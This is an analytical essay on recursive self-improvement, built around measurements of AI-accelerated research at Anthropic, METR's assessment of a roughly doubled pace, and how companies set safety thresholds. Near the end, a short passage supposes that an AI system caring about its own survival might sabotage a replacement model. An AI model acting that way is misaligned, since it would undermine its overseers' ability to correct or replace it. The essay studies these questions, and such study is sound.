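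Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He thinks it matters little whether intelligence belongs to an individual or a larger system, because if a hundred agents together behave like one coherent agent, the practical consequences are the same.

In another reply, Yudkowsky uses the game of Go to discuss the knowledge that civilization stores. Human knowledge of Go is contained in a vast record of past games and in the heads of living masters. Even a talented person who had to reinvent the game alone could not expect to beat a professional. The program AlphaGo began with recorded human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play alone and was far better than any human within three days. Yudkowsky asks why other knowledge should be so different,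 since human civilization also had to teach itself.

A Go program can play a huge number of games against itself, and the rules settle who won each one, whereas scientists have to run experiments, which take time and often have unclear results. AlphaGo Zero does show that a machine can sometimes do without centuries of accumulated culture, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast this could happen in science. It is also not an example of the loop itself. Yudkowsky says the rapid progress in Go involved nothing he would remotely consider a "seed AI", his term for a system that starts improving itself.

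A more direct reply to the historical argument is Yudkowsky's 2013 point that nobody could reinvest civilization's gains in better brains. This is a good reason not to treat civilization's growth rate as a limit on AI, but it is not evidence that AI would grow faster, because the returns on such reinvestment could also be poor.

### Measuring the loop in chips

We can avoid most of the dispute over what counts as a tool or a mind by asking how much better the system gets at improving itself when the tool improves. The effect could be anywhere from zero to large enough for self-improvement to accelerate.

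Even self-copying comes in degrees. Yudkowsky points out that a machine might manufacture 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one last expensive computer chip. If a fixed supply of outside parts is the only limit, a machine that makes 90 percent of itself allows ten times as many machines as one that makes none, 99 percent allows a hundred times as many, and only 100 percent removes the limit.

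Chips are a good case for measurement because engineers used them to design later chips, and because we have a figure for the change in research productivity behind Moore's law. That productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, according to research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, which Thorstad cites. Chip capacity doubled about every two years throughout that period.

At one doubling every two years, 43 years is about 21.5 doublings, or a roughly three-million-fold improvement. Since the pace stayed the same while each unit of research came to achieve only an eighteenth as much, the industry must have been using about 18 times as much research effort by the end. That is 14 percent more effort for each doubling.

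We can use this to estimate the strength of the loop. Suppose that no work is duplicated, so doubling the research effort doubles the speed of progress. If the effort had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling of chip capacity would have cut the growth rate by about 13 percent, because the problem would have become harder. This makes *r* about 0.8 in the equation *Ȧ = kAʳ*.

| Research effort, 1971 to 2014 | Growth rate | Improvement in chips by 2014 |
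|---|---|---|
| Rises eighteenfold, as it did | Constant | About 3 million-fold |
| Stays at its 1971 level | Falls | About 1,100-fold |

An improvement of 1,100-fold is still enormous, so a loop too weak to sustain its own pace can achieve a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion about acceleration. They report elasticities well below 1 in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, so these industries need more and more research to keep growing steadily.

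The figure of 0.8 already includes the help engineers got from their tools. They had faster computers and better design software nearly every year, and research productivity still fell eighteenfold. Without that help, it would presumably have fallen further. The loop through chip-design software existed, but it was too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

The shortfall was smaller than the eighteenfold fall might suggest. To keep up the pace with fixed research effort, each doubling of chip capacity would have had to make researchers 14 percent more productive, on top of the help they were already getting. If chips had supplied all the research labour, each doubling would have doubled that labour, far more than needed. On the same assumptions, *r* would have been about 1.8.

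This gives the restrictive answer some support. Replacing the human designers could turn chip progress from a slowing loop into an accelerating one, even if the new designers were no more intelligent than the old ones. But this would happen because the designers would multiply along with the chips, and a tool that took over enough of their work would have a similar effect. The calculation also assumes that the past relationship continues and that faster computers can do all of an engineer's work, including the parts that involve waiting for factories and laboratory tests. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has.

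### Population and the forecast for 2026

Human population is the clearest historical example of a loop that did accelerate. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described how it could work. If everyone is equally likely to think of something useful and anyone can use the idea, twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. For most of history, better technology let the land feed more people, so the population grew until it reached the new limit, and the larger population produced more ideas.

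In the simplest version, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so *r* is 2 and the growth is hyperbolic. The 1960 forecast of an infinite population on 13 November 2026 came from a curve of nearly this shape, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted to historical population figures.

A simple hyperbola fit world population closely for a while. On a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2026, the population in any year equals a fixed number divided by the years left until 2026. Thorstad gives the world population as 1.6 billion in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975. Multiplying each by the years left gives about 202 billion and 204 billion, so the same hyperbola fits both. The table uses 200 billion as the fixed number.

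| Year | Years left until 2026 | Population on the hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 126 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 51 | 3.9 billion | 4 billion |
| 2000 | 26 | 7.7 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2016 | 10 | 20 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 2025 | 1 | 200 billion | 8.2 billion |

In 1975, the population totals alone gave little reason to reject the curve, although the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. That rate has since fallen below 1 percent a year, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

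The restrictive answer would exclude this loop because it required no change in the human brain. Growth accelerated because there were more people, though their minds were much the same as their ancestors'. A growing number of AI researchers could speed up research in the same way, without becoming more intelligent. Together with EURISKO, this suggests that a change in the designing mind is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration.

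Von Foerster's curve also could not show which part of the loop broke. As people became richer, they chose to have fewer children, so new technology no longer led to a proportionate rise in population. People did not run out of ideas in the 1960s, and farmers went on to grow far more food, but this could not make up for that weakened link.

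## Whether automated AI research counts

Von Foerster's forecast failed because one link in the loop weakened while the others held. The loop in AI research also has several links, and companies often announce progress on one as if it were progress on all of them. The first is AI's share of the work, or how much of it models do instead of people. The second is AI's effect on research output, or how much more a laboratory discovers or builds than it would without AI. The third is AI's effect on the next model's research ability, or how much better the successor is at finding further improvements. The loop depends on this last effect.

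Each of these can rise without the next one rising. A model could take over all of a laboratory's programming without raising the laboratory's output, and any extra output could go into a better image generator, which does no research.

### AI's share of the work

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

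In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise it. This figure measures tasks and the other measures lines of code, so the two don't conflict. Claude can write nearly every line even when an engineer decides what to build, explains it in detail and corrects the result.

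The 26 percent also limits what this kind of delegation could achieve alone. Suppose that all tasks used to take equal time and that the tasks Claude leads now take people no time. The staff would then get through 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much work as before. That is well short of the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic in November. If AI caused most of that doubling, much of its help must have come on tasks that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them.

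OpenAI has instead published a figure for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote the July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown a hundredfold in six months. Inference means running a trained model. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research, which seems reasonable, because OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments. But the figure doesn't measure how much the research produced.

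A high share of model-written code is a poor guide to output. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, as before, and a model adds 700. The model's share is 87.5 percent, and there is eight times as much code. If another engineer stops programming and has a model write the same 100 lines, the model's share is 100 percent, but there is no more code than before.

### From more code to more research

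In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The overstatement could be large. If each doubling of code brought only 20 percent more finished research, eight times as much code (three doublings) would multiply research output by only about 1.7.

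Kwa, a researcher at METR, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same eightfold rise. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, and researchers used to spend half their time coding, then even writing code instantly could only double their output, and they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that code can partly replace other work, unless much of the code is surplus.

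The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula, allows for such replacement by giving each kind of work a weight. If coding has a weight of one half, eight times as much code raises output by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. With a weight of one quarter, output rises only 1.7 times. METR's *Notes* summarise Kwa's conclusion as a more than twofold uplift for individual Anthropic researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the argument, which assumes that the extra lines of code are about as useful as the old ones. The *Notes* also report that even when changes by recent AI agents pass a standard set of tests, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of them. Anthropic's figure avoids part of this problem because it counts only code that the company accepted.

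In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much AI increased their output. The median answer was that Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which was sensible because Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Four years of low-priority repairs probably contribute much less to developing the next model than four years of the company's most urgent research.

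On one straightforward interpretation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. According to the post, an effect that large is very unlikely. Anthropic also expects that the true figure in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggested.

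The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

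Still, a company whose staff were 12 times as productive might progress only about twice as fast, because research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third in the same formula, making staff 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by 2.3, and making them four times as productive multiplies it by 1.6.

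Experiments would be better evidence than polls, but they have become harder to run. METR's second study of open-source developers (2026) compared work with and without AI for 10 developers from the first study and 47 new ones. For the new developers, AI changed task time by an estimated 4 percent, with a confidence interval that included zero. METR nevertheless thinks that AI from late 2025 probably sped these developers up. The developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment, so the measured effect could be far too small.

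### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

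The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

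METR's figure for the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given shortly before in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

None of this shows what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, that guess attributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 to AI. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.6. METR regards the 80 percent as very uncertain and believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

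Infobae lists METR's reasons for caution about the estimate, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. The estimate may also soon be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup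 would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. That may well be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but it means the public has to trust METR on the 80 percent.

Even a true doubling would not by itself show that the loop is accelerating. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20 every year, progress sped up once. If they gain 20 points one year, then 25, then 32, something keeps increasing the pace. A year of data with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish these cases. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the result.

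The dates when internal models finish training don't reveal the generation time either. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October. The gap of a month or two between models could be shorter than the generation time, because training runs can overlap and the first model may have contributed little to the third.

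### Whether each model is a better researcher

Research ability is harder to measure than coding or benchmark scores, although Anthropic has published three tests that come closer to it.

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. But it does show that the models have become much better at making well-defined changes towards a fixed goal.

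In another test, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

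The remaining test concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real projects when one of its researchers had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the project's outcome, then picked the better of Claude's suggestion and the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64 percent in April 2026.

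Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 percent among the best evidence for acceleration without mentioning that Anthropic selected moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still informative because every model was tested on the same moments, but neither figure means that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

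Results on whole research projects are less encouraging. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design, run and interpret a study, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

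These results are fairly consistent. Newer models are much better at improving something against a fixed score and somewhat better at choosing the next step, but they still have difficulty choosing the question and abandoning a bad idea. The tests measure how well models do research, but none measures how much a better researcher improves its successor.

### The 15 percent threshold and the 9 percent estimate

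Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that missing link. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three terms exceeds 1, and they have rough values for two of the terms.

They put the return to research at 1 and the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5. For the condition to hold, the unknown term, the effect of capability on research effort, must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because they define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index, this term is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

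To test whether each point raises productivity by that much, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure from Anthropic's survey. If every point raised productivity by the same percentage, each added about 9 percent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make engineers nearly 12 times as productive.

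So the loop appears too weak at present, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and have done so steadily enough for their ratio to give the return to research.
- More efficient algorithms raise capability exactly as much as more computing power does, at every scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on LSTMs and Transformers suggest otherwise.
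- An engineer's uplift equals the rise in total research effort. It is probably larger, because chips do part of the work.
- Each of the 16 points added the same percentage.

The first assumption matters most for the comparison with 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows how each estimate would change the threshold if research effort still tripled and nothing else changed.

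| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 percent and the conclusion reverses. Counting OpenAI's hundredfold rise in compute for coding would instead raise the threshold. If running AI researchers took up 5 percent of research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year, total research effort would grow about 3.6-fold instead of threefold. The same progress would then have taken more effort, putting the threshold at about 18 percent. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this adjustment because nobody outside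 the companies knows the spending shares.

The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, while the loop depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to. The October polls suggest the same, since the reported uplift doubled from one model to a later one. If those reports are accurate, the doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the two models were no more than 4.5 points apart, or 1.5 points if labour counted for only a third of research effort. The gap between those models could show whether the threshold was met, but informal polls are weak evidence either way.

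### What the companies' thresholds measure

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks, policies that tie stronger precautions to particular model abilities. The three frameworks below all include AI research but measure different things. The OpenAI entries come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entries from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

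| Company | Threshold | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2 | Pace of progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Help to the staff |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Research ability or generation time |
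| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Automatability |

None of these tests measures the strength of the loop. A company could pass the test for pace with a single doubling that leads to no further speedup. It could also fail every test for some time with a loop above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because such a loop can start slowly. Testing for pace still makes sense as safety policy, since a company that progresses twice as fast has half as long to find problems with each level of capability, whether or not the pace keeps rising.

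Still, a threshold for pace is only as clear as the measurement. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

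In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading METR's November report, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

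METR's own results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. "About 2" would have been a more accurate summary than "not yet 2". A company that must take costly precautions at 2 has a reason to prefer "not yet 2", but that doesn't show that Anthropic chose the wording for this reason.

### What the "self" is

People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether AI research at Anthropic is *self*-improvement. Claude helps people train another model, which then replaces it, but it doesn't improve its own weights, the values a model learns in training. There are at least four candidates for the "self".

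| The "self" | What one turn of the loop changes | Does it improve itself today? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Nothing, because the next model has new weights | Hardly ever |
| A model with its scaffold | The tools and instructions around the model | Yes, in experiments with coding agents |
| A line of models, such as Claude | The model that does the work | Yes, with a great deal of human help |
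| A laboratory with its staff and chips | Potentially everything | Yes, like any company that gets better at research |

On the narrowest view, recursive self-improvement requires self-reference, meaning that a system must examine and change itself. Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine does this, because the code it can rewrite includes the code that searches for improvements. A model that helps train its successor need not examine itself. On this view, today's automated research does not count, however fast it goes, because it is one machine building another.

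Whether a model helps build its own successors makes little difference to how fast AI improves. Suppose that Anthropic used only OpenAI's models for its research, and OpenAI used only Anthropic's. No model would contribute to its own line, yet each company's progress would speed up the other's, and both might advance about as fast as they do now. A structural definition fits this case better, because it requires only that the product of one round do some of the work in the next. Under that definition, the two companies form one loop.

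Whether a successor counts as the same self could also matter if an AI system cared about its own survival. Such a system might work hard on an improved version of itself but sabotage a replacement. That would affect whether the next round of improvement happens, which is why Good suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself.

The measurements depend on whether the self is the model line or the laboratory. If the self is Claude, the researchers who work with it are an outside input, and the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds their number fixed. If the self is Anthropic, hiring is part of the loop, so Anthropic would be improving itself if it earned more from better models and used the money to hire more researchers.

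People still contribute the parts that models do worst. At Anthropic they choose the problems, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach has reached a dead end. They also review code, and Anthropic reports that this has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so it can't yet replace human reviewers. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's automated "research intern" also works on well-defined tasks under human direction.

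Favaro and Clark argue that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person could steer far more work. Amdahl's law limits that gain. If choosing directions took up 5 percent of the original work and Claude did everything else instantly, the same staff could get through at most 20 times as much research. For gains to keep compounding, models would have to take over some of the remaining 5 percent or make people better at it.

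Salvaggio doubts that current models can replace human judgment in improving themselves, and asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that calls every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". An automatic loop needs a source for that signal, such as a test that a program can pass or fail. Salvaggio argues that current models can't generate signals of the same quality for every layer of their own design. Copies of one model also share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which amplifies the sound until it is only noise.

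The comparison works for a system that judges its own research without any outside check. It fits Anthropic's laboratory less well, because the staff bring in new ideas and a training run can fail however highly a model rates its own plan. Researchers can also test many efficiency improvements without relying on anyone's judgement, by measuring how much computation a new method saves. Salvaggio's criticism therefore counts mostly against the claim that a line of models could soon improve without people. It is compatible with METR's finding that a laboratory of people and models has roughly doubled its pace, although it gives a reason to expect a smaller speedup on tasks that no program can grade.
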